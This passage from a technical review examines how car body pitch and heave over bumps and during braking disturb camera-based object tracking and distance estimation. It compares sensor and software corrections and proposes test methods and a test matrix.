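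Mahdian and colleagues tested a different correction on real driving. Their module calculates how the car's own movement shifts each object in the image, using the car's forward speed and turning rate from its motion data and the object's distance from a depth map, rather than by comparing images. It then removes that shift inside the Kalman filter. They added the module to four trackers and ran them on 21 KITTI sequences. The table shows the average number of identity switches per sequence and HOTA, a combined score for detection and tracking quality. An identity switch occurs when a tracker gives a car a new identity or confuses it with another car.

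| Tracker | Identity switches | HOTA |
|---|---|---|
| OC-SORT | 53.2 → 14.1 | 67.7 → 70.2 |
| Deep OC-SORT | 108.4 → 85.2 | 64.7 → 66.5 |
| ByteTrack | 22.0 → 14.7 | 70.1 → 71.8 |
| BoT-SORT | 72.3 → 58.0 | 55.4 → 57.2 |

Correcting for camera motion removed almost three quarters of OC-SORT's identity switches. BoT-SORT, which already uses the images to correct for camera motion, had the lowest HOTA score, far below ByteTrack, the tracker it builds on. Adding a correction for rotation alone raised BoT-SORT's switches from 72 to 86, perhaps because it then corrected for the same turn twice. Correction also had mixed effects in simulation. On a winding route in CARLA, OC-SORT's switches fell from 19 to 7, but on a simpler route Deep OC-SORT's rose from 55 to 129.

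These tests did not cover vertical motion. Mahdian and colleagues treat the effect of the car's rotation on the image as purely horizontal, so their module would leave the whole 17-pixel jump uncorrected. Adding pitch would be mathematically simple, since the vertical formula has the same form as the horizontal one. A car turning a corner rotates in one direction for several seconds, which gives an ordinary filter time to adapt, but on a bump the rotation reverses within half a second. Correcting for rotation could therefore help more on bumps than in corners, provided that the measured pitch rate arrives without delay.

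In general-purpose tracking, the detector matters more than the matching. *Beyond the Survey* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared trackers from 2016 to 2025 on videos of pedestrians, athletes and dancers. Better detectors improved the results by more than 10%, while better matching improved them by less than 5%. It is still unclear whether this holds on a bump, and the Coventry simulation can't settle the question because its detections were perfect.

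Correcting the tracker would also solve only half of the Coventry problem. The tracker needs the camera's rotation since the last frame to match boxes, but distance estimation needs the camera's angle to the road. Adding up the rotations between frames gives an estimate of that angle that drifts. At 10 km/h, the dropout was longest even though the tracker was already following the car well.

### Evidence from real roads since 2019

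No one seems to have published a replication of the bump simulation. Coventry University's record of the study lists nine citations, which is few for a paper presented as opening a new line of research.

The closest follow-up is by Jahoda and Čech, whose software spots bumps and potholes under the vehicle ahead. It uses a neural point tracker to track up to 400 points on that vehicle and averages their vertical positions, instead of using a Kalman filter with boxes. In 92 of their 157 events in ordinary traffic, the camera car was crossing something uneven at the same time.

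The Coventry study scored each method by the area under its ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.97 when the camera car was on a reasonably smooth road and 0.53 when it crossed an uneven surface without software correction. A standard method for estimating camera motion between two frames raised the uneven-surface score to 0.59. The study's own method, which estimates only pitch and starts each estimate from the previous one, raised it to 0.66.

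The task is harder than following a car for collision warning because it depends on detecting a movement of a few pixels. A system can lose this signal and still track the car. But the roads, suspension and traffic were real, and even the best correction recovered less than a third of the performance lost to camera motion.

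## Correcting for the motion or reducing it

The distance estimator in the Coventry study went wrong because it used the camera's mounting angle at a standstill. In *The Correlation between Vehicle Vertical Dynamics and Deep Learning-Based Visual Target State*, Weber and Kanarachos suggest measuring the car's pitch in real time and using that instead. But the formula requires the angle between the camera and the road, and most of the sensors in a car measure something slightly different.

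### Inertial sensors

An inertial measurement unit (IMU) contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure how fast the body is turning. Software calculates an angle by adding up the gyroscopes' turning rates over time. This is fast enough to follow a bump, but the errors also add up. A gyroscope that reads 0.05 degrees per second too high makes the angle wrong by half a degree after 10 seconds.

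Jahoda and Čech saw this drift in their speed-bump test. The car ahead was on a smooth surface, so its corrected position should have stayed near zero. It stayed closest to zero when they estimated the pitch from the images. The pitch angle from a smartphone's IMU drifted and gave a poor correction, though a better IMU would drift more slowly.

Accelerometers can limit the drift because they sense the direction of gravity, but they also sense every other acceleration. Braking at half the acceleration of gravity tilts the apparent vertical by 27 degrees, while the example car dives by about 1.5 degrees. Designers therefore use the gyroscopes for fast changes and let the accelerometers correct the angle slowly. The open-source driving assistant openpilot estimates the car's orientation by combining noisy readings from several sensors in a Kalman filter, according to *How Does openpilot Work?*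 by its developer, comma.ai.

Even a perfect result gives the angle relative to gravity, not to the road. On a steady 5% climb, a car is parallel to the road but tilted 2.9 degrees nose-up from horizontal. If the software treated that tilt as the camera's angle to the road, it would place the tyres of a car 30 metres ahead above the horizon and could not calculate the distance to it.

One way round this is to use only recent changes in the angle and let older ones fade. This works well for bumps, which last about a second, and it also removes any constant error in how the IMU sits in the car. That error can be large enough to matter. NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the manual for a set of driving software, gives an accuracy of under 0.4 degrees after 11 minutes for an IMU that calibrates itself on the road. But the fading also removes tilts that last. With a time constant of 2 seconds,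 the software would be correcting only about a quarter of the dive by the end of a hard stop from 50 km/h, which takes 2.8 seconds, and it would never correct for the tilt caused by a load in the boot.

In the Baidu patent application *Obstacle Perception Calibration System for Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2021), Jiang, Luo and colleagues proposed a different use of inertial data. Their system measures the car's vertical acceleration and uses a bump to see an obstacle from a second viewpoint. If the perception software has mistaken a car for a triangle, the image from the new height may show the missing corner. The idea looks weak at ordinary distances, because raising the camera by 6 centimetres changes the line of sight to a car 30 metres away by only a tenth of a degree. Pitch moves the image much more but reveals nothing new, because it only turns the camera. Vertical acceleration is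 also a poor guide to pitch, so it cannot supply the angle that the distance formula needs.

### Suspension height sensors

Cars with adjustable ride height often carry a sensor at each wheel that measures the height of the body. *A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications*, a study by engineers at the supplier Valeo, uses these sensors to correct the camera pose. The method works like this:

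1. With the car settled and unloaded, the software records the four heights and fits a plane through them.
2. While the car drives, it fits a new plane to the live readings.
3. It calculates the rotation that turns the first plane into the second, and the change in average height.
4. It applies both to the stored extrinsic parameters of each camera.
5. It adds the car's position and heading, which it gets from the wheel-speed and yaw-rate sensors.

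For small angles, the pitch comes down to one line. If $\Delta h$ is the change in height at each wheel and $L$ the wheelbase,

$$\theta\approx\frac{(\Delta h_{fl}+\Delta h_{fr})-(\Delta h_{rl}+\Delta h_{rr})}{2L}$$

where the letters stand for front, rear, left and right. In the hard-braking example, the front drops by 32 millimetres and the rear rises by the same amount, which gives the expected 1.5 degrees nose-down. The sensors follow load, braking and cornering equally well, and they do not drift. The readings also stay correct on a steady slope, because the wheels tilt with the road.

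The Valeo engineers checked the position and heading against precise satellite positioning. The error at the end of the drive was 0.46 metres in a simple manoeuvre and 0.82 metres in a complicated one. The engineers had no reference measurements for the suspension part, so they judged it by eye in two applications. One was the overhead parking view, which is stitched together from four wide-angle cameras. The correction reduced the visible breaks where the images joined. The other was software that marks moving objects in the image. When the car rolled in a turn or accelerated hard, this software wrongly marked parts of the static scene as moving, but did so much less with the correction. This is a gain in perception as well as in the pose estimate, but the only evidence for it is two example scenes, without a score.

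The printed camera angles may also have the wrong sign, in addition to the mismatch in size described earlier. The corrected heights lower the front camera and raise the rear one, so the car is nose-down, but the corrected angles seem to turn the front camera up and the rear camera down, as if the car were nose-up. This assumes that 90 degrees means level and smaller values point down, which fits the other cameras. A correction with the wrong sign would double the error. The improved pictures suggest that the software used the right sign and the table is wrong, but anyone who wants to copy the method should check.

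Bumps are a more basic problem. A sensor of this kind measures how far the body is above the wheel, so the method treats all four wheels as being on flat ground, which is wrong while a wheel is on a bump. In the earlier example, when the rear wheels are on top of the 10-centimetre bump, the tail has risen only about 3 centimetres. The rear springs are therefore compressed, and the sensor readings correspond to a car about 1 degree nose-up, when it is actually about 1.3 degrees nose-down. For another car 30 metres ahead, the flat-ground formula gives a distance of 60 metres without any correction and about 210 metres with this one.

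The readings are correct again as soon as the wheels return to flat ground, so they are useful for the rocking that follows. Unlike these readings, an IMU handles the crossing well but lasting tilts badly. Using both would make sense, but the Valeo study did not test this.

### Horizon, lane lines and background points

Software can also measure the camera's angle to the road from an image that shows the horizon or lane lines that meet at a vanishing point. MonoEF, the 3D detector described earlier, learns to do this within its network.

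Mapbox's *Dynamic camera calibration* describes how the company's driver-assistance software finds pitch and roll from the vanishing point. Mapbox notes that two crossing lines are enough in principle but not in practice. The algorithm does not estimate the camera's height and assumes 1.3 metres unless the application supplies a value. With that default, distances calculated by assuming flat ground are 7% too short for a camera at 1.4 metres and 48% too short for a truck camera at 2.5 metres.

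Many streets have no visible horizon or lane lines. Weber and Kanarachos include a photograph of one from their own recordings, in which a parked vehicle also hides the speed bump. Speed bumps are common on residential streets like this, so the method may be unusable where it is most needed.

Jahoda and Čech avoid the need for lines by following whatever texture the background offers. Their software matches points between successive frames and discards those on other vehicles. It assumes that the car moves straight ahead without rolling or turning, and searches for the single pitch angle that best explains how the remaining points moved. The search gives little weight to points that fit badly. If the result is $\hat\varphi$, the corrected vertical position of the tracked vehicle is

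$$\hat y_c=\hat y-f\tan\hat\varphi$$

This is one of the few corrections with a measured benefit on ordinary roads. Across all of Jahoda and Čech's traffic recordings, the area under the ROC curve for spotting bumps under the car ahead rose from 0.64 without correction to 0.80 with it. A standard method that estimates the camera's full motion reached 0.75. They attribute the difference to the fact that the standard method has to estimate more quantities and starts afresh in every frame. Their method runs in real time on consumer hardware. It needs visible texture, so it may fail in dense fog or a tunnel, but they say such a failure is easy to detect, and the software could then switch to the IMU.

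The gain applies to sudden movements within about a second. Matching points measures the change in angle, not the angle to the road, so a distance estimator would still need a starting angle from another source.

With two cameras, the software doesn't have to assume that the car is moving straight ahead. Badino, Franke and colleagues (2006), in *Stereo Vision-Based Detection of Moving Objects Under Strong Camera Motion*, estimated the 3D position and movement of many points at once and used the static ones to work out how their own car was moving. Their system found independently moving objects in real time even when the car's motion was far from planar, which includes pitching and heaving. A stereo pair also measures distance from the difference between its two images, so ranging depends much less on the camera's angle to the road.

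### Calibration over minutes

Production systems do correct for the camera's angle while driving, but mostly to account for differences in mounting rather than suspension motion. openpilot runs on a device that owners fix to their windscreens, so the camera's direction varies from car to car. A process called calibrationd estimates the device's angles, and openpilot then warps each image into a standard frame aligned with the vehicle's pitch and yaw before passing it to the driving network. *How Does openpilot Work?*, written in 2021, gives the different mounting positions as the reason for this step.

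*Discussion*, a page from an online tutorial on automated driving, explains how to estimate the camera's angle from the direction of travel. Visual odometry estimates the camera's movement from its images. If the car is driving straight and fast, the direction of that movement is the car's forward axis, and its position in the image gives pitch and yaw. The method assumes zero roll. Since the direction of travel runs along the road, the estimate should also include a steady tilt from a loaded boot.

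A single frame would be a poor basis for this. If the body is rising at 0.5 metres per second while the car travels at 20 metres per second, the direction of travel is off by 1.4 degrees. The names of the settings in openpilot's test code (reproduced by Qodo, a software-testing company) show that openpilot collects its measurements in blocks and filters them by speed and turning rate. The test code also limits how far pitch and yaw may spread.

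Averaging makes the calibration reliable but unresponsive to bumps. When the vehicle's nose dips, the warp doesn't change, so the network receives an image with a shifted horizon.

NVIDIA's software takes a similar approach, tracking image features to estimate a camera's full orientation and height. NVIDIA argues that lane-keeping needs such accurate pitch and yaw that relying on the factory calibration alone is unrealistic. That is a good reason to calibrate on the road, but doing so does not help with a disturbance that lasts only a second.

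### What a late correction leaves behind

A correction has to match the image in time. Suppose the body pitches by $A$ degrees either way at a frequency $f_p$, and the software applies each angle a time $\tau$ too late. The largest remaining error is

$$e_{\max}=2A\sin(\pi f_p\tau)$$

For a swing of 2 degrees either way at 1.5 Hz, a delay of 50 milliseconds leaves an error of $4\times\sin(0.236)=0.93$ degrees, nearly half the original. The table also shows the range of distances that the flat-ground formula would give for a car 30 metres ahead of a camera 1.4 metres above the road.

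| Delay | Largest angle left | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.19° | 28 to 32 m |
| 33 ms (one frame) | 0.63° | 24 to 39 m |
| 50 ms | 0.93° | 22 to 46 m |
| 100 ms | 1.8° | 18 to 94 m |
| No correction | 2.0° | 17 to 119 m |

A correction delayed by 111 milliseconds, one-sixth of the body's oscillation period, does not improve the estimate, and a longer delay makes it worse. The remaining error is largest when the body passes through level, which is when an uncorrected system would be right.

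Delay has several sources. The Valeo study's sensor readings arrive 10 to 20 milliseconds apart, a rolling shutter spreads one image over many milliseconds, and any filter that smooths a noisy angle delays it. Software can avoid most of this delay by keeping a short record of angles with their times and using the one that matches the moment of exposure. That angle has usually arrived by the time the image has been processed, so the correction then depends mainly on how well the clocks agree. A moving mount or an active suspension can't use this method, because it has to act while the body is moving.

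### Steadying the image

Digital stabilisation shifts or warps each frame so that the scene appears to stay still. For a pure rotation, this can be geometrically exact. If $K$ holds the camera's intrinsic parameters and $R$ is the rotation that undoes the pitch, a pixel $\mathbf{u}$ moves to

$$\mathbf{u}'\sim KRK^{-1}\mathbf{u}$$

where $\sim$ means equal after dividing by the third coordinate. Distance does not appear in the formula, so one warp is right for the whole image. Heave is different, because it moves near objects more than far ones, and no single warp can undo it.

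The correction loses a strip at the edge of the picture. At the bottom of the example bump's 2.2-degree swing, the image has moved by 41 pixels. Keeping a margin of that size above and below leaves 92% of a 1,080-row image. The loss seems modest for a front camera.

Bombini and colleagues wanted a stabiliser that could handle a range of oscillation frequencies and amplitudes and work in many environments. Jahoda and Čech note that video stabilisers usually have a different aim, which is to remove fast shaking so that the video is pleasant to watch. Smoothing the video is enough to help a tracker, because its predictions fail on sudden movement. Estimating distance also requires the horizon to be on a known image row, which smoothing alone does not ensure.

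According to Weber and Kanarachos, a stabiliser usually keeps one object in the scene at the same position in the image. If that object were the car ahead, the stabiliser would also remove the downward movement that shows the gap closing. Weber and Kanarachos worry less about this than about lag in emergency manoeuvres and cropping that hides something relevant.

A side study tested YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN on stabilised images. Stabilisation made the picture steadier overall, but on bumps the image blurred once vertical acceleration exceeded 3 m/s², and neither network detected any objects in the blurred images. The validation drives at 19 to 31 km/h reached 3.5 m/s², so the blurring would occur on ordinary bumps at ordinary speeds.

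This result is striking but hard to check. Weber and Kanarachos offer more information on request, but they did not publish details of the stabiliser, the number of images or the exposure time, or report whether the networks found objects in the same frames before stabilisation. Blur from a 10-millisecond exposure would be only about 5 pixels at their highest pitch rate, which should not hide every object. Either the exposures were much longer or the stabiliser added blur, perhaps by blending frames. The result is a reason to test a stabiliser together with the detector that will use its images, but it does not show that stabilisation in general makes detection worse.

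### Moving the camera

A mount that turns the camera to counter the vehicle body's motion works during the exposure, so it can reduce blur as well as displacement. Dickmanns (1999), in *An Expectation-based, Multi-focal, Saccadic (EMS) (inertially stabilized dynamic) Vision System*, describes an early example, MarVEye, which is a cluster of three or four small video cameras on a fast pan-and-tilt platform. Two wide-angle cameras together cover more than about 100 degrees and overlap in the middle for stereo vision. A third has a mild telephoto lens for the central part of the scene. Telephoto lenses benefit most from a steady mount because they magnify the shaking along with the scene.

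Günthner, Glasauer and colleagues (2006), in *Biologically inspired multi-sensor fusion for adaptive camera stabilization in driver-assistance systems*, built an inertially stabilised platform for following a target. Its algorithms, modelled on biological ones, adapt to manufacturing tolerances, so the platform can use cheap parts and would be affordable in a wide range of vehicles. They report that their first road trials showed clear advantages over a camera fixed to the car, but their summary gives no figures for image steadiness or tracking accuracy, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was. A related paper, *A Motion Device for a Stabilized Vehicle Camera System* (Wagner, Gunthner and Ulbrich, 2006), points out that many applications need a camera that can both hold its image steady and turn towards an object.

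A moving mount has to react quickly, because at the highest pitch rate in the Coventry drives, 0.5 radians per second, a delay of 10 milliseconds leaves an error of 0.3 degrees. If the mount holds the camera level with gravity, it also brings back the slope problem, since the camera keeps its angle when the road tilts. The camera's extrinsic parameters also change constantly, so the software needs a precise reading of the mount's angle for every frame. That is manageable for one front camera, but a car with six cameras feeding a BEV network would need six moving mounts and have six sets of changing parameters. For such a car, correcting pitch in software looks like the better choice unless blur is the main problem.

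### Less motion from the suspension

The remaining option is to reduce the body's motion. A semi-active suspension changes the strength of its dampers while the car is moving, and an active one can also push or pull on the body. In the example car, doubling the damping after a bump would shorten the rocking from 1.2 seconds to 0.6. Firmer dampers would pass more of the push to the body while the car is crossing the bump, so the timing of the change matters.

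Braking is the easier case for an active suspension. Keeping the example car level while it brakes at half the acceleration of gravity takes about 1,300 newtons at each axle, and the braking signal is available before the body moves.

To adjust for a bump, the system needs information about the road ahead. *Perception based suspension control* (2019), a US patent, describes a car that receives a map of the road surface with a resolution of a few millimetres and compares it with what its own lidar and cameras detect. The car then calculates how and when to adjust the suspension at each wheel. For a pothole, it can stiffen the suspension on that side so that the wheel does not drop in, and for a bump, it can soften the suspension or lift the wheel. It can also steer around the obstacle. Jahoda and Čech cite a commercial system with a similar purpose, Mercedes-Benz's Magic Body Control, which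 uses a forward-looking stereo camera to prepare the suspension.

Weber and Kanarachos recommend active suspension but note that the controller needs the size of the bump and the exact time of impact, and that the car takes the full disturbance if it fails to detect the bump. Their more elaborate proposal, in which a controller predicts how the car's body will respond to a detected bump and corrects the sensor data accordingly, has the same weakness, so neither method works when a parked vehicle hides the bump.

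The method of Jahoda and Čech can help with hidden bumps because it relies on the movement of the vehicle ahead. Its main limit is range. In tests with a 6-centimetre speed bump and gaps of about 3 to 40 metres, the signal stood out from the background only below 20 metres. At 50 km/h, 20 metres is 1.4 seconds of driving, so a car keeping a two-second gap, or 28 metres, would be too far back. The signal also comes from a one-second window, which may shorten the warning.

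The method is also much less reliable while the camera car is itself crossing something uneven. Even with the pitch correction, its average accuracy across bumps and ordinary road was only 63% in that situation, where chance is 50%. On a bad road, the suspension would therefore often adjust for bumps that were not there.

None of this shows that reducing body motion improves detection or distance estimates. A suspension tuned for ride comfort, the patent's goal, reduces acceleration, whereas the camera needs a steady pitch angle. These goals only partly overlap. Repeating the eighteen crossings in the Coventry simulation with several spring and damper settings would be an easy way to test the difference.

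### Slowing down for bumps

Every car can slow down, whatever its suspension. Salvi and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the speed of their one-tenth-scale car as it approached a series of bumps. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and learns from a score. The score in the version they chose was

$$R=-100\,p\,(\ddot z-9.8)^2-75\,(\dot x-\dot x_d)^2$$

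where $\ddot z$ is the vertical reading of the accelerometer (9.8 m/s² at rest), $\dot x$ the speed and $\dot x_d$ the desired speed. The quantity $p$ is the share of the camera image that the bump fills, so vertical acceleration costs more as the bump gets closer. To make the bumps easy to find, Salvi and colleagues covered them with yellow tape and counted the yellow pixels.

The network trained for 500 runs in simulation and 20 more on the real car. After the simulation training alone, it slowed the car just as the bump came into view. After the real-car runs, it slowed slightly later but chose a much lower speed over the bumps. The car travelled at roughly 0.5 to 1 metre per second, and its peak acceleration was significantly lower than at a constant 1 metre per second. Salvi and colleagues chose this score over two alternatives because it gave the lowest acceleration in simulation. One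 alternative, as printed, has a plus sign that would reward the network for shaking the car near a bump, so the comparison was unfair unless that is a misprint.

The paper was motivated by perception, and it opens with pictures of the car leaving its path after a bump while running a camera-based lane-centring program. The disturbance was larger at 5 metres per second than at 0.1. But the experiments measured only vertical acceleration, and did not measure how much better the lane-centring worked at the speeds the network chose. The yellow tape also removed the hardest part of the task on a real road, which is seeing the bump.

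Slowing down makes the car safer even though its distance estimates are no better. The longest dropout in the Coventry simulation came at 10 km/h, but the car covered much less ground during it than at 60 km/h.

The car should also finish braking before it reaches the bump. Slowing from 50 to 20 km/h at a gentle 0.2 g takes 41 metres and pitches the example car by about 0.6 degrees, enough to make a car 30 metres ahead appear to be 39 metres away. If the warning comes only 20 metres before the bump, the car has to brake twice as hard and pitches twice as much.

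### Radar and lidar as cross-checks

Radar and lidar (laser scanning) measure distance from the travel time of a signal, so they do not need to assume flat ground. At the bottom of the 2.2-degree swing, where the uncorrected camera formula puts a car at 170 metres instead of 30, a lidar's distance to the same point on the car changes by a few centimetres at most. Radar can also measure closing speed directly, which avoids the false closing speeds that a pitching camera produces. In 2021, openpilot's speed control relied mostly on lead cars and combined the network's estimates of them with radar.

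Merging camera and radar detections needs care when the car hits a bump. If the software pairs detections by distance, a camera estimate of 170 metres and a radar reading of 30 metres for the same car look like two cars. Pitch hardly changes an object's horizontal direction, so direction is a safer basis for pairing. Weber and Kanarachos warn that this kind of fusion needs a thorough plausibility check and robust thresholds for how far sensors may disagree.

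Radar and lidar sit on the same body as the camera and pitch with it. They still measure distance accurately, but they point in the wrong direction. A level laser beam from a roof 1.8 metres high normally passes over the road. When the nose dips by 2.2 degrees, the beam hits the road 47 metres ahead and misses everything beyond. A car 30 metres away appears more than a metre too high, which matters if the software uses height to separate obstacles from the road surface.

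A spinning lidar also takes time to complete a scan. The one on the Coventry car made ten turns a second. At a pitch rate of 0.5 radians per second, the body tilts by 1.4 degrees in the half turn between scanning ahead and scanning behind, so the front and rear of one scan no longer fit on the same flat road. Lidar also needs calibration. NVIDIA reports that lidar self-calibration achieves errors under 0.3 degrees in angle and 3 centimetres in height after up to 10 minutes. An error of 0.3 degrees shifts a point 60 metres away by about 30 centimetres. Like the camera's calibration, this one is too slow to track the body's motion over a bump.

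## Testing for the problem and arguing that a vehicle is safe

A disturbance that lasts about a second can easily be missed in an ordinary test drive. Jahoda and Čech found about ten clear bumps or potholes per hour of driving, mostly in city traffic. If each one disturbs the image for 1.2 seconds, the disturbed frames make up about 0.3% of the drive. Missing every object in those frames would barely lower a detector's overall score. A useful test therefore has to create the motion deliberately, and there are four main ways to do this.

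| Method | Real parts | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Warping recorded images | Scene, light, sensor noise | Heave, suspension, the car's reaction |
| Simulation with a vehicle-dynamics model | None | Real images, real tyres and mounts |
| Shaking a camera or car on a rig | Camera, blur and, with a whole car, suspension | Forward motion, moving traffic |
| Instrumented driving | Everything | Exact repetition |

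### Warping recorded images

Warping saves effort by reusing drives that people have already labelled. As in image stabilisation, a single warp can reproduce a rotation exactly but not a change of height (heave). To imitate heave, the software would need to know the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A raised camera would also capture surfaces that were hidden from the original camera, which a warp cannot supply. Leaving out heave does little harm for a front camera filming distant traffic, but it makes warping unsuitable for parking cameras.

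Many tests, including the one by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, give each image its own random tilt. A real car body sways gradually, so its angle changes little between frames. Suppose the typical (root-mean-square) tilt is 1 degree in both cases. With independent angles, the typical change between frames is 1.4 degrees, which moves the example camera's image by 26 pixels. With a steady 1.3 Hz sway at 30 frames per second, the change is 0.27 degrees, or 5 pixels. Random tilts therefore make a tracker perform worse in the test than it would on the road.

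Random tilts have the opposite effect on software that averages its distance estimates. Averaging ten frames reduces a random 1-degree tilt to 0.32 degrees, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Ten frames of the sway cover less than half a cycle, so the errors cancel much less and 0.72 degrees remains.

When a car hits a bump, the same wheel movement causes pitch, heave and blur, so the three are correlated. Testing with random tilts also removes this correlation. A test that samples each quantity separately includes combinations that a car body rarely produces.

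A better warp applies the angles from a measured or simulated bump crossing in their original order and turns all the car's cameras together. To add blur, the software can average several copies of each frame, warping each copy by the camera's angle at a different instant of the exposure. A 5-pixel streak needs at least five copies. The original frames should come from a smooth road in good light, or they will already contain blur.

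Testers also have to specify whether positions are relative to the tilted car or to the road, because an object's height can differ by more than a metre between the two. If the network outputs positions in one frame of reference and the labels use the other, correct boxes count as errors.

### Simulating the car

In a simulation, unlike in a test on recorded images, the car can react to the camera software's output, so the test can show how a perception error makes itself worse. For example, if the nose dips and the software overestimates a distance, the car brakes later and harder, which makes the nose dip further.

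The simulated car needs a suspension, but how detailed it should be depends on the test. In *Why Suspension Models Are Important for Off-Road AV Simulation* (2022), Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software, lists models ranging from the quarter-car to finite-element models, which divide a structure into many small flexible pieces. It argues that more detail is not always better, because detailed models need more computing power and many parameters that are hard to estimate. It considers simulating the bending of tyres and chassis unnecessary for accurate pitch and roll.

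That is reasonable for the slow sway of the body. It is less convincing for wheel hop or for a crossing at 60 km/h, where the tyre may almost leave the road. Applied Intuition also leaves suspension linkages out of its models because they slow the simulation and add little accuracy. In many cars, those linkages resist brake dive, so a model without them could roughly double the dive. In the earlier braking example, doubling the dive changes the calculated distance from 42 to 68 metres. The post gives no measurements of how much accuracy the simpler models lose.

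A simulation also needs to model the suspension of the vehicle ahead. According to Applied Intuition, many perception systems learn to recognise braking from the way another vehicle's nose dips. A simulated lead car that always stays level would lack this cue.

Testers can also skip the images and feed errors directly into the driving software. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* calls this injecting performance insufficiencies. It distinguishes general insufficiencies, defined by their effect on perception, from those specific to a particular sensor technology. For the example bump, a tester could make the reported distance to a car 30 metres ahead drop to 18 metres and then jump to 170, and see whether the vehicle brakes too late. This tests how the vehicle would respond to such an error, but not whether the camera would produce it.

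### Shaking the camera or the whole car

A rig can tilt only the camera or move the whole car, usually with a hydraulic post under each wheel. Tilting only the camera is enough to measure blur or check the timing of a pitch correction, if the camera keeps moving during the test. The licence-plate study described earlier used fixed tilts, which can reveal geometric errors but not delays.

When a test shows traffic to the camera on a screen, heave shifts the picture too far. If the screen is 1 metre from the lens and the camera rises by 6 centimetres, the picture shifts by 64 pixels, whereas a real car 30 metres away would shift by 2. Rotation shifts the picture by the correct amount, as long as the camera turns about its lens.

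A whole-car rig includes the real springs, dampers and camera mount, and can repeat the same motion hundreds of times as the light changes. The camera needs a clear view of parked cars or other targets at known distances. The car does not move forward, so nothing in view gets closer and the rig cannot test closing speed or the timing of a collision warning.

### Driving over real bumps

Instrumented driving is the only method that includes every step from the road to the brakes. To isolate the effect of a bump, drivers should make runs with and without it, at the same speed and with the same target and light. A removable rubber bump would make this easy. Comparing city streets with motorways would mix the effect of bumps with differences in traffic and background.

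The true distance to the target should be measured with a method that the car's pitching does not affect, such as precise satellite positioning in both vehicles. The camera and the motion sensor also need a shared clock, because matching the recordings by hand, as in the Coventry study, is not accurate enough when the car hits a bump.

### Matching the measure to the harm

| Harm | Suitable measure |
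|---|---|
| Blur hides objects | 2D AP or recall, by object size |
| A wrong camera angle changes the estimated distance | Distance error with its sign, by range |
| A 3D network misplaces objects | 3D AP and bird's-eye AP |
| The tracker loses a car | Minimum IoU and identity switches |
| The software has no usable distance | Longest continuous time without one |

Unlike 2D AP, 3D AP responds to distance errors, but it scores each box only as a hit or a miss. For an object 30 metres away, an error of 3 metres and an error of 100 metres can each count as one miss, although they affect braking very differently.

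Testers should keep the sign of each distance error, because only overestimates delay braking. They should also average the errors separately for each distance range, because the error from pitch grows steeply with distance.

Leaving out frames in which the flat-ground formula gives no finite distance lowers the average error just when the system performs worst. Counting these frames as time without a usable estimate avoids this. The definition of that measure should specify whether it is the longest continuous period or the total, which the Coventry study left unclear.

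The length of that spell matters only in relation to how quickly the car can stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge detectors in this way. They require the average confidence of several detectors to be high enough while a stop sign is still farther away than the stopping distance. At speed $s$ in km/h, with reaction time $r$ in seconds and road friction $f$, they calculate the stopping distance in metres as

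$$d=\frac{s\,r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is 26 metres on dry asphalt (friction coefficient $f=0.75$) and 51 metres on wet asphalt ($f=0.25$). The study covered weather, light and hidden signs, but not body motion. Confidence would also be the wrong measure for a pitching camera, because a detector can identify a car with high confidence while the software misjudges its distance.

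The stopping distance is still useful. The next table adds the distance a car would cover during the Coventry dropouts, assuming dry asphalt, a one-second reaction time and a system that cannot start to react until the dropout ends.

| Speed | Normal stopping distance | Distance during dropout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 3 m | 6 m | 9 m |
| 40 km/h | 20 m | 10 m | 30 m |
| 60 km/h | 36 m | 23 m | 59 m |

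With a stationary obstacle 30 metres ahead, the two-second dropout at 10 km/h leaves a large margin, while the 0.9-second dropout at 40 km/h leaves none. Ranking systems by dropout time alone would wrongly rate the two-second dropout as the more dangerous.

### A possible test matrix

Tests should cover the range of bumps that cars meet on the road. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) uses limits from road maintenance. For general roads, it lists steps of 40 millimetres, ruts of 30 to 40 millimetres and potholes of 20 centimetres (presumably their width). For high-speed roads, the step limit is 30 millimetres. Elsewhere, it gives a 15-centimetre step as the point where a road needs repair, which is hard to reconcile with these limits.

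When the front wheels of a rigid car with a 2.5-metre wheelbase drop off a 40-millimetre step, the nose tips down by 0.9 degrees, and the flat-ground formula places a car 30 metres away at 46 metres. A test matrix that stopped at 40 millimetres would still leave out ordinary streets, because maintenance limits describe defects and don't cover the speed bumps that road authorities build. The bumps in the Coventry road tests were 80 to 120 millimetres high.

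| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Road | Flat, 4 cm step, 8 cm bump, 12 cm bump |
| Speed | 10, 20, 40, 60 km/h |
| Load | Driver only, 100 kg over the rear axle |
| Dampers | New, half strength |
| Light | Day, night with a 30-millisecond exposure |
| Target distance | 10, 30, 60 m |

These values give 384 combinations. A single run can include targets at all three distances, so 128 runs cover them all. Repeating each run five times, with the bump shifted slightly relative to the timing of the camera's frames, makes 640 runs. That is practical in simulation but probably not on a test track.

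The track tests could use a flat road and the 8-centimetre bump, at 20 and 60 km/h, with both loads, by day and at night. Running each combination five times with new dampers would take 80 runs. The 60 km/h runs would cover speeds that the Coventry road tests did not reach. Stationary targets should be beside the lane so the car can pass them safely. Extra runs with hard braking on a flat road would cover brake dive.

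### Datasets that record body motion

*MIPD* is one of the few driving datasets with dedicated vibration sensors. It contains 126 sequences from city streets and a campus, with 8,568 labelled frames and 90,983 labelled objects. The car had vibration sensors at its doors, along with a camera, a laser scanner, radar, an inertial sensor, a light sensor and a microphone. One computer recorded data from the camera and laser scanner, and another recorded vibration, light and sound. The team aligned the two computers' clocks by hand.

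The dataset sorts vibration into three classes by vertical amplitude, which the team calculated by integrating acceleration readings.

| Class | Amplitude | City | Campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–10 micrometres | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| II | 10–50 micrometres | 35.7% | 43.3% |
| III | Over 50 micrometres | 2.6% | 5.3% |

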